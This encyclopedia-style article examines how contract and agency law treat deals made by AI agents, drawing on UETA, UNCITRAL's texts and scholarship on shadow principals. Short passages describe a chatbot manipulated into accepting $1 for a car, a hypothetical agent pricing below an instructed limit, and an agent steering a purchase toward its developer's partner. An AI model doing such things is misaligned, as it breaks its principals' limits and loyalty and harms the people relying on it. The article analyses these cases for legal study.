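# The legal capacity of AI agents to make and break agreements with humans

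## What contract law asks, and where an AI agent fits

The question of AI agents' legal capacity is whether software can itself make or break an agreement and, if it cannot, whose agreement it makes. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can act on other systems. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent chooses a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, books the flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes. This creates at least two contracts, one with an airline and one with a hotel, and the traveller may not have read either.

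Businesses use AI agents to quote prices, take orders and handle complaints. The deployer is the business or individual who puts an AI agent to work, the developer is the company that builds it, and the counterparty is the other party to the deployer's deal. All three are legal persons, but the AI agent is not. This creates a problem because contract law governs what persons do to one another.

### Offer, acceptance and breach

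A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. It usually begins with an offer, which is a proposal definite enough that the other party can complete the deal just by saying yes. Saying yes is called acceptance. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) lists the two further requirements of English law. Each side must give or promise something in exchange, which is called consideration, and there must be an intention to create legal relations, which distinguishes a sale from a promise to come to dinner.

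Parties to an agreement often understand it differently. Courts therefore apply an objective test, asking what a reasonable observer would take the parties' words and conduct to mean and disregarding their private thoughts. The classic English authority is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought oats from a farmer believing they were old, found that they were new, and refused to pay. The judges would not release him merely because he had misled himself about the oats. The result would have been different if the farmer had known that the trainer understood him to be promising old oats.

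This test suits machines fairly well, since nobody has to find out what, if anything, went on inside them. Holder and McDonald think it may accommodate offers and acceptances from AI systems, at least where the system stays within limits set by people who intend to enter legal relations. But the test only determines what the words mean, and somebody must still have said them. Lawyers meet this requirement through attribution, the rule that treats an AI agent's output as the act of a particular person. In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission for trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting as a template for national statutes. Its guide to the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) separates attribution, which identifies the person behind the output, from liability, which other rules determine.

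In civil-law countries, where private law rests mainly on codes, lawyers often describe contract formation differently. A German lawyer would say that a contract consists of two matching declarations of will, each an outward expression of an intention to bring about a legal result. UNCITRAL's guide similarly describes contracts as coming from "expressions of will that are communicated between the parties". German judges also read a declaration as a reasonable recipient would have understood it, so German law is closer to *Smith v Hughes* in practice than its vocabulary suggests. Still, the vocabulary makes the software's role harder to ignore, because if a declaration needs a will behind it, a judge has to say whose will a software-generated declaration expressed. Kern's *From Code to Consent* treats the validity of machine-made declarations as a real obstacle to cross-border trade, because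 each national law has its own solution.

Breach is a failure to do what the contract requires, without a legal excuse. The usual remedy is damages, a sum that puts the injured party where performance would have put it. Under the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), damages cover only losses the parties could reasonably foresee when they made the contract. A party can also break a contract before performance is due by making plain that it will not perform. Lawyers call this repudiation, and it lets the other party end the contract and claim damages. AI agents can be involved in breaking or ending a contract as well as in making one. UNCITRAL counts non-performance, changes to the terms and termination among the matters in which a business may use an automated system.

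Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a law firm's note on recent English guidance, distinguishes responsibility that people take on voluntarily, as they do by contract, from liability that the law imposes on them. If nobody agreed to anything, a disappointed customer has no contract to sue on and has to rely on negligence, consumer protection or some other duty that does not depend on agreement.

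### A company, a child and a parking machine

Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties. The Law Commission describes it as a bundle that commonly includes owning property, owing obligations, entering contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name. Legal capacity is narrower, and means a person's power to change their own legal position, for instance by signing a lease.

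A company has both rights and duties. It can own a warehouse, owe debts and make contracts, though it needs directors and staff to act for it. Its rights and duties differ from a human's (a company cannot vote or marry), but nobody doubts that it is a legal person for the purposes of a sale.

A child has full legal personality but only limited capacity to make contracts. A ten-year-old can inherit a house, and a careless driver who injures her owes the compensation to her, not to her parents. Yet she cannot commit herself to buying a car on credit. English law holds children to contracts for necessaries such as food and clothing, and lets them withdraw from most others.

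A parking machine has neither legal personality nor capacity. A contract results when a driver inserts coins and the machine prints a ticket, but no driver thinks the machine owes her a space. As the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, a legal person set the terms beforehand, and the machine or the sign beside it displays them. The machine has no capacity because, without personality, it has no rights or duties and therefore no legal position of its own to change.

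An AI agent today, like a parking machine, has no legal personality. The Law Commission took this as its starting point for England and Wales in 2025. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* did the same. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it as a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges that publishes opinions on how existing law applies to new technology. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final version of 7 July 2026 starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. The statement does not bind any court, and it covers unintentional harm, which is a wider subject than contract. However, its position on legal personality met no serious competing view.

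Some American states exclude AI from legal personhood by statute. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) dates the laws of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah to 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that, according to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, and forbade every governmental entity to grant it to AI or recognise it in AI. A Utah judge therefore could not treat an AI agent as the debtor in a contract case. More such laws may come, since *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay critical of them, counts related bills in twelve states since 2022. In a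 contract dispute, these statutes only rule out the AI agent as the party who owes. Other rules determine whether the deployer owes instead, or nobody does.

The exclusion also does not depend on any finding about intelligence. The Law Commission points out that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of legal personality, and neither can negotiate. Legislatures and courts grant this status for their own reasons, and they could extend it to AI agents or continue to refuse it however capable the software becomes.

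Capacity concerns a person's power over their *own* legal position. Something that lacks that power might still be able to change somebody else's position, and much of the disagreement about AI agents is about whether that idea makes sense.

### Channel, representative or party

When a business sells its goods through an AI agent, the agent can be seen as a channel for the business's communications, like a letter or an order form on a website. A channel adds nothing of its own, so whatever comes out of it counts as the business's own words, and the channel needs no permission. Trade has worked like this for decades with electronic data interchange, in which companies' computers exchange standard order messages. Holder and McDonald call those systems "passive conduits" for transactions that humans programmed in advance.

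Gilbert + Tobin's comparison of machines, from the parking machine to the AI agent, shows how far lawyers have already extended the idea of a machine as a channel for its operator's words. The car park's operator knows the price on the sign. An airline may not know what fare its pricing algorithm will quote, but it chose the formula. In algorithmic share trading, neither the buyer nor the seller knows the price at the moment of sale, but each chose a formula that fixes how their side will behave. The deployer of an AI agent chooses no such formula, and the agent can propose terms that nobody wrote and that the deployer could not have worked out beforehand. Calling those terms the deployer's own words therefore takes more argument than it did for the car park.

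The AI agent might instead be a representative of the business, as a shop assistant is. A legal agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, and to change the principal's legal position. Whether the principal is bound depends on that authority. Say that a shop tells its assistant never to discount by more than a tenth, and she sells a lamp at half price. She has exceeded her actual authority, but the customer may still be able to hold the shop to the sale if she had apparent authority, meaning that the shop made it look as though she could set prices. The shop may also adopt the sale afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Treating the AI agent as a representative therefore means asking what the business had permitted and what the customer had reason to think it had permitted, which is unnecessary if the AI agent is only a channel. But the law of agency requires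 the legal agent to be a person, as Gilbert + Tobin notes.

The AI agent might instead be a party to the contract, which would mean that it made the promise and owed the goods itself. It would then need assets of its own, because otherwise a claim against it would be worth little. The Law Commission discusses legal personality for AI as a possible and perhaps radical reform, and lists the complexity of letting an AI system hold funds and assets among the reasons against it.

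Writers sometimes conflate these roles. Holder and McDonald, summarising current English law, describe the AI as "an instrument of its principal, much like a traditional agent" acting with actual or apparent authority. This description treats the AI as both an instrument and an agent, but only an agent, such as a shop assistant, has authority that it can exceed. In most sales the confusion does no harm, because the business has to honour the deal on either description, but it matters when the AI agent does something its deployer had forbidden.

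### Forty desks

The owner of a small firm needs 40 desks. A furniture retailer lists the model she wants at €900, so the order would normally cost €36,000. The retailer's AI agent agrees to sell her all 40 at €90 each, or €3,600 in total, and no employee of the retailer sees the exchange before it ends. ("Agrees" is shorthand. The AI agent generates a message that would count as agreement if a human salesperson had sent it.)

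If this is a contract and the retailer refuses to deliver, the owner can ordinarily claim damages equal to the cost of buying the same desks elsewhere, minus what she would have paid the retailer. If other shops charge the list price, that comes to €36,000 − €3,600 = €32,400. If there is no contract, she has no such claim and pays the market price.

In variant A the agreed price is €700 a desk, or €28,000 in total. This is about 22 per cent below list and looks like an ordinary bulk discount, whereas €90 looks like €900 with a zero missing. The law often releases a party from a mistake that the other side knew or should have known about. The retailer in variant A may be just as unhappy, but it has much weaker grounds for getting out of the contract.

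In variant B the price is €90 again, and the owner also uses an AI agent, which finds the retailer and places the order. Now no human on either side has read the terms, and it is hard to say what the buyer knew or should have known about the price.

Gilbert + Tobin describes a similar incident in the United States, in which a man told a General Motors dealer's chatbot that offers were irrevocable and then got it to accept $1 for a new car. The owner of the small firm has a stronger case against the retailer because, unlike him, she was not setting a trap.

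Lawyers hold three main views of a deal that a retailer's AI agent makes. Some see the AI agent as a tool, so its message commits the retailer as if a manager had typed it. Others would apply the law of agency, under which the retailer's obligation depends on the authority it gave the AI agent or appeared to give. A third group thinks AI systems should be able to contract in their own right, and that the law should allow some of them to hold assets and owe performance themselves.

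The views differ on four points. The first is whether a promise made by a business's chatbot is the business's own. The second is whether anyone has agreed to terms that no human has read, and what such agreement consists of. The third is whose knowledge counts in deciding whether a deal stands when the AI agent gets the price or the terms wrong. The fourth is who has broken the contract when an AI agent cancels an order or stops work halfway.

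## The view that an AI agent is a tool and its user is bound

Most present law treats an AI agent as a tool. On this view, someone who deploys an agent to deal with other people agrees in advance to the deals it makes. For example, a furniture retailer that sells desks through an AI agent does not need to form a new intention to sell when a customer asks for 40.

Lawyers who hold this view usually explain it by the user's intention. According to Kern, the prevailing opinion in Germany is that putting an AI system to work shows a general intention to conclude contracts, which covers everything the system then does. The user is bound by any message that looks to its recipient like the user's binding declaration. American lawyers took a similar view in 1999 when they drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) as a template for state laws. They wrote in their official comment that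 when machines are involved, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use ...".

### A car park and a lapsed insurance policy

Judges first applied this idea to much simpler machines. *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a decision of the English Court of Appeal, concerned an automatic car park in London. When Thornton drove up to the entrance, a light turned green and a machine issued a ticket. The ticket referred to conditions posted inside, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was hurt when he returned for his car, and the company relied on that condition.

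Lord Denning held that the notice at the entrance was the company's offer and that Thornton accepted it by driving in and setting off the machine. Nobody at the company had to know that he was there. Denning wrote that a customer who uses such a machine is "committed beyond recall", so conditions on a ticket issued afterwards came too late. The other two judges agreed that Thornton should win, but mainly because the company had done too little to draw his attention to such a harsh condition. One of them, Lord Justice Megaw, left open exactly when the contract arose. The famous passage on machines and offers is therefore Denning's reasoning alone, although none of the three judges doubted that Thornton had a contract with the company.

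The third judge, Sir Gordon Willmer, observed that a customer who gets a ticket from a clerk has at least a theoretical chance to object to the conditions, while a customer facing a ticket machine has none. But a customer can object to an AI agent's terms, and the agent may generate better ones in reply. A court might therefore be more willing to hold her to conditions that she saw in such an exchange before she committed herself.

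In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), a United States federal appeals court held State Farm to a car insurance policy that its computer had reinstated against the company's wishes. The driver had let the policy lapse and then had an accident. The computer later reinstated the policy with effect from a date before the accident, and State Farm argued that it should not be responsible. The court wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and attributed the reinstatement to the errors and oversights of State Farm's own people.

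The court's conclusion applies to AI agents more easily than its reasoning does. The court assumed that a computer only follows its programmers' directions, so every odd output results from human error. But nobody at the retailer or the developer wrote an instruction that turned €900 into €90, because developers train a model on data rather than writing out its answers. If the retailer still has to honour the price, the reason must be something other than a programmer's mistake.

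UNCITRAL offers such a reason in its guide to the Model Law. It starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in trade bears the risk of the system's output, whether or not anybody programmed or foresaw the message. The principle has a good deal in its favour, because the retailer chose to use the AI agent, profits from it and could have capped its discounts, while the buyer of the desks had no control over it. But it is a rule about who should carry a risk. The German opinion stretches the word "intention" a long way by treating it as a finding about what the retailer intended, since the retailer never intended to sell at a tenth of the list price.

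### Statutes on "electronic agents"

Judges could manage with ordinary contract law, but legislatures stepped in to remove doubt, which is greatest in cross-border contracts. Kern gives the example of a buyer whose AI system orders parts from a foreign seller. The order may be valid under the buyer's law, but if the seller's law does not recognise declarations by autonomous systems, the seller may invoke that law to deny that there was a contract. Kern thinks a party may always do this, but in the European Union the Rome I Regulation allows it only if it would be unreasonable to judge the party's conduct by the law that otherwise governs the contract. Even with that limit, there is enough uncertainty to trouble a business that orders parts in many countries.

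Every American state except New York has enacted UETA, and New York has its own statute. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to messages, without review or action by an individual. The name is misleading because the drafters did not mean an agent in the legal sense, and in their comment they call the electronic agent a tool. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006; reporter Deborah DeMott) likewise treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

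Section 14 of UETA has three rules. The electronic agents of two parties can form a contract between them even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract, for instance when the individual freely does something that she has reason to know will complete the deal, such as pressing a button marked "buy". The terms of the contract depend on the other law that applies to it.

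The rule for individuals applies to the owner who orders 40 desks from the retailer's AI agent. In variant B, where she also uses an AI agent, the rule for two electronic agents applies. Proving that no employee saw the exchange would not help the retailer in either case. However, under section 14, ordinary contract law determines whether she gets the desks at €90.

UETA's drafters assumed a program that works within preset limits, but their comment recognises that programs might one day be able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and changing their own instructions. They suggested that courts could then read the definition of an electronic agent to cover such programs. So UETA probably covers today's AI agents, but its drafters did not work out whether the user's intention could still "flow from the programming" of a machine that had rewritten its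 program.

In 2000 Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, which applies to interstate and foreign commerce and has almost the same definition. Under it, a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, "so long as" their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The proviso is easy to read past, but it takes back much of what the rule seems to give. A retailer that admits the AI agent's message was its own cannot complain that a machine sent it. A retailer that denies this is free to argue the point, and E-SIGN has no test for deciding it. (States that adopt UETA in its official form can also displace much of E-SIGN, so in most of the country UETA matters more.)

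The United Nations Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 uses the term "automated message system" rather than "agent". Under article 12, a contract between such a system and a human, or between two such systems, is not invalid solely because no human reviewed each action or the resulting contract. Kern finds it unclear whether UNCITRAL meant the article to cover autonomous systems that work without human review, because UNCITRAL's explanatory note treated autonomous action as a possibility "at least in theory". The wording seems broad enough to include them, though, since it covers contracts that no person reviewed at all.

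The Convention applies only to parties with places of business in different states, so article 12 would not apply when a small firm buys desks from a retailer in its own country. The Convention also excludes purchases for personal or household use. Kern counts 20 countries that have ratified it. The United States and the United Kingdom have not, and China has signed but not ratified it, according to UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of its texts, dated 1 September.

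### The Model Law and two words its drafters avoided

The Model Law updates and supplements the Convention's rules on automated contracting, according to a secretariat note on merging UNCITRAL's electronic commerce texts (UNCITRAL, 2026). Article 1 of the Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The drafters added the word "necessary" to the Convention's definition so that a system would not fall outside the law merely because a manager supervised it.

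Article 1 also specifies that the system may be "deterministic or non-deterministic". A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, while the output of a non-deterministic system varies within a range of probabilities, so two customers who ask it the same question about desks may get different prices. This phrase covers AI systems without using the term "artificial intelligence", which the drafters left out to keep the law neutral between technologies.

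Article 2 applies the Model Law to every type of contract, including sales to consumers. It also lets other rules on automated systems, such as consumer protection law or AI regulation, override the Model Law. A country could therefore enact the Model Law and still forbid the use of AI agents to sell loans, for example.

The central rule, in Article 5, is that a contract does not lose its validity or enforceability solely because no human reviewed or intervened in the actions that formed it. The same protection applies to each separate action by the system, and not only in sales. UNCITRAL gives the example of an insurer's system that generates and sends the rejection of a claim. A further paragraph, on contracts that a machine performs, is optional. Some participants in the drafting thought it could be harmful, because readers might infer that automated performance would make a contract invalid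 without the paragraph.

Under article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to cover failure to perform a binding contract. If the retailer's AI agent confirmed an order but never passed it to the warehouse, the retailer would be in the same position as if a clerk had forgotten it. The drafters first considered requiring the system's operator to make it comply with the law. They dropped this when they shifted their focus to the contracting parties, because the operator may be someone else, such as a trading platform.

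UNCITRAL also worded the Model Law to preserve the idea that an AI system is a tool. The Model Law does not call AI systems "autonomous", though people often do, because UNCITRAL did not want to imply that they have an independent will. For the same reason, article 5 uses "action" instead of "decision". In UNCITRAL's account, the system generates the outcome of a decision-making process, and the decision maker is whoever deployed that process.

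The word "action" has a legal purpose. If a statute called the €90 price the AI agent's own decision, the retailer's lawyer could argue that the retailer had decided nothing, which would be a serious argument in a country where a contract needs two declarations of will. The word "action" gives the lawyer no basis for that argument. The drafters acknowledged that it may be hard to trace an AI system's output to the will of a particular party, and that advances in AI had renewed the debate over whether such output expresses the user's will at all. They therefore stipulated that automated systems are "tools with no independent will or legal personality". The stipulation is useful because it settles how a court should treat the systems, but it would not persuade anybody who thinks they have become more than tools.

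### Which countries have enacted it

UNCITRAL's overview of September 2026 lists no enactments of the Model Law. This is only weak evidence that no country has enacted it, because the overview has no column for the Model Law, although it has one for a model law of 2022. Countries that want a rule of this kind do not need to adopt the whole Model Law.

In May 2026, for example, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which replaces the term "electronic agent" in the country's law with "automated message system". The new section 14B follows article 12 of the Convention almost word for word, though Mauritius has not joined the Convention. Its only substantive addition is to protect contracts that machines perform as well as those they form, as the optional paragraph of the Model Law would. The act does not mention the Model Law, and it adds no rule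 for attributing a machine's message to a person. It will come into force on dates to be fixed by proclamation.

Other countries may follow by using another template, described in *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw. The template aims to make it easier for Commonwealth states to adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including the one on automated contracting.

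### Can ordinary contract law cope?

A slow take-up would matter little if ordinary contract law could already deal with AI agents, as Zhai (2026) argues in *Autonomous systems*. Zhai examines the legal status of AI systems, the validity of the contracts they form and the treatment of unexpected outputs, and concludes that none of these requires a special legal regime. Zhai reaches this conclusion even though the paper describes AI systems as able to formulate and execute contractual decisions independently, and uses the words "autonomous" and "decision", which UNCITRAL avoided.

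This view is plausible in the case of the forty desks because the sale already has two parties with legal personality, the retailer and the small firm, so the AI agent needs no legal status of its own. A court can apply the objective test and the rules on obvious mistakes to the agent's message as it would to a clerk's. UNCITRAL's drafters likewise thought a special rule for unexpected outputs unnecessary, and they made the one they wrote, article 8, optional.

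But the flexibility of existing doctrine supports the tool view less than it first appears to, because flexible rules can accommodate an AI agent in more than one way. One judge might treat it as a mere channel, while another might borrow from the law of agency. Neither would need a special regime, yet they could disagree about whether the owner gets her desks at €90. Zhai's conclusion also does little to reassure Kern's buyer, who worries less about gaps in any one country's law than about differences between countries.

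### What is left after the machine defence has gone

UETA, E-SIGN, the Convention and the Model Law all stop a party from escaping a contract merely because a machine made it. Such a contract may still be invalid for other reasons.

Suppose the retailer and the small firm had a framework agreement requiring a manager to sign any order above €3,000. The order for the 40 desks is above that limit, and nobody signed it. Article 5 of the Model Law would not overcome this problem, because the objection is now that the order lacks the human signature the parties agreed on. Formal requirements raise a similar problem. Kern lists Argentina, Chile and Viet Nam among the countries that require international sales contracts to be in writing, and Article 5's rule about human review does not settle whether an AI system's message counts as writing.

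It may not even be clear that the AI agent made an offer. Under section 14A of the Mauritian act, a proposal open to everyone who uses a website is normally only an invitation to customers to make offers, even if the site lets them place orders interactively. So the list price of €900 would not be an offer. A price that the AI agent quotes to one named customer looks more like an offer, but the section was plainly written for web shops, and a court would have to decide how to apply it to a conversation.

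The American statutes are mostly written as if it were obvious who is bound. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and its drafters count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. This works well if it is clear whose electronic agent it was. UNCITRAL's older Model Law on Electronic Commerce, from 1996, attributes a message to a business if it came from a system programmed by the business, or on its behalf, to operate automatically. That suited companies that ran their own computers. But a retailer today may rent its AI agent from a software company that built it on another company's model, and offer it to customers through a marketplace owned by a fourth company. UNCITRAL recognised that parties now use systems over which they have little control, and article 7 of its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting attributes an action to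 the person who uses the system for that purpose.

The texts settle even less about which terms bind the deployer. UETA leaves the terms to other law. The drafters of the Model Law considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind when a machine handled the transaction, for example from how the system was designed and put into operation, but left the matter to judges. Parties can fill some of these gaps themselves, and UNCITRAL has told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and other expert organisations on model contract terms for automated contracting, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), a report by observers from a legal research centre. Such terms should help companies that trade with each other regularly, but they will help less when a customer who has no earlier agreement with a retailer asks for 40 desks in a chat window.

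The tool view also has trouble explaining why instructions to an AI agent can matter to the buyer. Suppose that the retailer had told its AI agent never to go below €800 a desk, and it agreed to €700 anyway, as in variant A. The price itself would not have warned the buyer. If the AI agent is only a tool, the instruction does not affect her, and the retailer must deliver. Many people would accept that result. But suppose that the retailer had announced the €800 limit on the same page as the chat window. The limit now seems relevant, and the natural explanation is that the buyer knew the AI agent had no permission to go lower. Since a mere tool cannot have or lack permission, a lawyer who holds the tool view needs another explanation, such as that the notice was part of what the retailer communicated to the buyer.

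## The view that the law of agency should apply

Some scholars would apply the rules that courts developed for dealings through other people to software, or at least adapt them. For example, they would treat an €800 limit displayed beside a chat window like a published limit on a shop assistant's authority.

### Agency between people

*An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (DeMott and Tan, 2025) describes agency in American and English law as a relationship based on consent, in which the principal keeps the right to control how the legal agent acts.

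A legal agent's actual authority extends beyond the principal's express instructions, because nobody can spell out every step of a task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, and picks up the phone before she can ask anything. She sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. She probably has authority to do so, because a reasonable person in her place would understand the instruction to allow it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) changes the facts so that the manager sets a limit of $100. If the assistant still spends $150, she has exceeded her authority and may have to pay the other $50 herself.

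The counterparty usually cannot see such instructions, so she may have to rely on apparent authority. This depends on what the principal said or did, so a legal agent cannot normally create it just by claiming to have permission. DeMott and Tan mention an exception for a principal who makes the legal agent the sole point of contact with the counterparty. Desai and Riedl point out that without some protection of this kind, a business could keep the good bargains its representatives made and disown the bad ones, and nobody could safely deal with a representative.

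A retailer can ratify a sale it had forbidden just by knowingly delivering the desks, and the sale then counts as authorised from the start. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who honoured the prices his AI tools had misquoted to customers. A lawyer applying agency law would call this ratification, but on the view that AI agents are tools, the quotes were already his own promises and he was only keeping them.

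When a legal agent had neither kind of authority and the principal does not ratify, the deal does not bind the principal. The counterparty can usually sue the legal agent for purporting to have authority, unless she knew that he lacked it. A legal agent who hides that he is acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract himself.

A legal agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. He must act for the principal's benefit, so he may not take secret profits, help the other side, compete with the principal or use confidential information for his own ends. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference. Because of this duty, the principal does not have to write an instruction against every possible form of cheating.

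The law treats the principal as knowing what the legal agent knows, if it relates to the agent's duties. If a customer tells a shop assistant that the desks must fit through a narrow door, the law treats the shop as knowing this, even if the assistant never tells the manager. DeMott and Tan call this a legal fiction. It helps customers, who would otherwise have to prove what happened inside the company.

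### What agency law would add

The best argument for extending these rules to AI agents is that they limit what the deployer has to answer for. On the tool view, a retailer can escape an unwanted promise only through some other doctrine, such as mistake. Under agency law, it would answer only for what it permitted or appeared to permit. A retailer that puts an AI agent on its website to sell furniture appears to let it agree prices and delivery dates, but not sell the warehouse. Ordinary customers would still be protected, because a secret instruction to the agent would not count against a buyer who had no way of knowing about it.

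Agency law also suits representatives who use judgement. An AI agent told to clear the stock of desks by Friday has to settle on a discount, whereas a parking machine has no instructions to interpret. The law of order forms and ticket machines does not address this kind of discretion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who wrote that agency law "fully contemplates" intelligent representatives who have discretion and sometimes act against the principal's instructions.

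The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White built the fullest version of this case in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which discusses what it means for software to know something, whom it serves and whether it can have a conflict of interest. By Kolt's account, they suggest that AI agents could be "constructive agents", which the law would treat as legal agents although they do not meet the definition. Their argument also allows the case for agency law to grow stronger as the software becomes more autonomous. They would also apply agency law's rule on knowledge, and their earlier paper, *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), tried to work out when a principal should count as knowing what its software knows. Their book also argues for legal personality, but the agency argument does not depend on it. *The Phantom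 Agent*, an article on Stanford Law School's website, treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" and uses agency doctrine to attribute their conduct to human principals.

Kolt borrows less from agency law, using it to find problems without arguing that courts should apply it directly to AI agents. Under one rule he would adapt, a principal who is careless in choosing, training or supervising a legal agent is liable for the resulting harm. He thinks a comparable rule could apply to the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He also draws on the idea that a legal agent who is unsure of the principal's wishes should sometimes ask, and suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. If the retailer's AI agent had checked with a manager before confirming 40 desks at €90, there would have been no dispute.

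He doubts that the parts of agency law that rely on rewards and penalties would work for AI agents. A salesperson on commission wants the money and fears dismissal, while an AI agent may respond to neither. Human representatives also often fail because of their motives, whereas AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as the retailer's agent did when it sold cheaply without being bribed.

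Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, would use agency law "only by analogy", as a specification for engineers of the harms that a well-built AI agent should avoid. For instance, engineers can build limits on authority into an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one piece of software will accept from another. The retailer could set its ordering system to reject any desk priced below €800. An AI agent cannot bypass that limit in the way a human assistant can ignore an instruction. Desai and Riedl would also add loyalty to alignment training, the stage of training that steers a model towards the behaviour people want. According to them, developers have mostly aimed to make models helpful, honest and harmless, none of which quite requires a model to put its user's interests ahead of a seller's or a developer's.

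An interface of this kind would prevent many bad sales, and it is probably the most useful proposal here for a retailer that wants to avoid trouble. It would not settle the legal question, because the AI agent could still tell the buyer that the desks were hers at €90 just before the ordering system rejected the price. A court would then have to decide whether that message committed the retailer. Chopra and White's proposal is relevant to that decision. Kolt mostly leaves it to other law, as do Desai and Riedl.

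### Shadow principals

This view assumes that it is clear whom an AI agent acts for, but Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks that it often is not. Lee calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they continue to influence the agents' behavior after customers start using them. Lee describes this influence as persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete.

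The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping AI agent whose developer has configured it to favour retailers who share revenue with the developer, using a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user never sees. Riedl and Desai describe a similar case in which a user asks for an item at less than $500, and the AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450. It buys the $450 one because the company behind the AI agent has a deal with that seller. The AI agent has stayed within the user's limit, so it has not broken the rules on authority, but a human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty.

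Agency law allows more than one principal to appoint the same legal agent for the same transaction, and a principal may consent to a conflict of interest after hearing the relevant facts. But both arrangements depend on disclosure, and a shadow principal is by definition hard to see. The number of companies involved makes the problem worse. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, lists the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it and the company that builds it into a product, as well as the user. Each adds instructions, and the developers' instructions usually override the user's for safety and security reasons.

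Some of this divided loyalty is good, because an AI agent that obeyed only its user would carry out illegal orders. The paper borrows the term "AI henchmen" for such systems. Human representatives do not have to obey unlawful instructions either, so safety rules alone would not set AI agents apart from them. The commercial steering is the more serious problem for agency law, because the duty of loyalty exists to prevent it.

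One solution is to treat the company behind the AI agent as the legal agent. The paper describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. Because LitAI is a company, it can owe loyalty to an author and pay damages for betraying her, and the paper concludes that it should take full responsibility for what its AI agents do. This works well for LitAI because it has agreed to represent authors. But a developer that rents sales software to a furniture retailer usually hasn't agreed to represent the retailer, and may state this in its terms of service.

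Lee would keep agency law but rework its existing tools to take account of developers. The Regulatory Review's article shows how much reworking that involves, since a hidden preference for certain shops does not look like a delegation of authority from anyone. The rework may matter less to the counterparty. The seller who gets $450 for the item doesn't know or care why the AI agent chose it, and could rely on apparent authority to keep the sale. The dispute would then be between the user and the developer.

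### An agent has to be a person

Deborah DeMott, the chief drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argues in her article *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, posted in May 2026, that an AI agent is an "instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and "not the common law agent of either". In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) reviews the article and largely agrees with it.

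DeMott mainly argues that agency is a continuing relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A legal agent owes loyalty, accepts control and is liable for losses he causes, so he needs assets of his own. Software cannot consent and owns nothing. She warns that calling it an "agent" risks "unmooring legal terminology" from the detailed rules that give the word its meaning. Someone told that his shopping software is his agent may think it owes him loyalty, though nobody has taken on that duty.

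The 2006 *Restatement*'s comment on computer programs includes the qualification "at present", which Kolt reads as leaving room for a different rule as the technology advances. He also notes that the comment cites only one article in support. That article compared such software to a machine that simply responds to its programming, a description Kolt considers out of date. These points weaken the *Restatement* as evidence about today's AI agents, but they do much less to weaken DeMott's 2026 argument, because becoming more capable does not give software assets or the ability to consent.

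A better answer to DeMott comes from cases where the representative had little or no legal standing. A child whose mother sends her to buy something can commit her mother to the purchase, despite the child's limited legal capacity. In Roman law an enslaved shop manager had no legal personality, yet his owner was liable on contracts the manager made within the scope of his appointment. So a representative can have the power to change someone else's legal position without having full power to change their own. But the child is a person, and the Roman rule was a special remedy created by magistrates. A modern legislature could create a similar remedy for AI agents. Until it does, a judge can apply agency law to them only by analogy.

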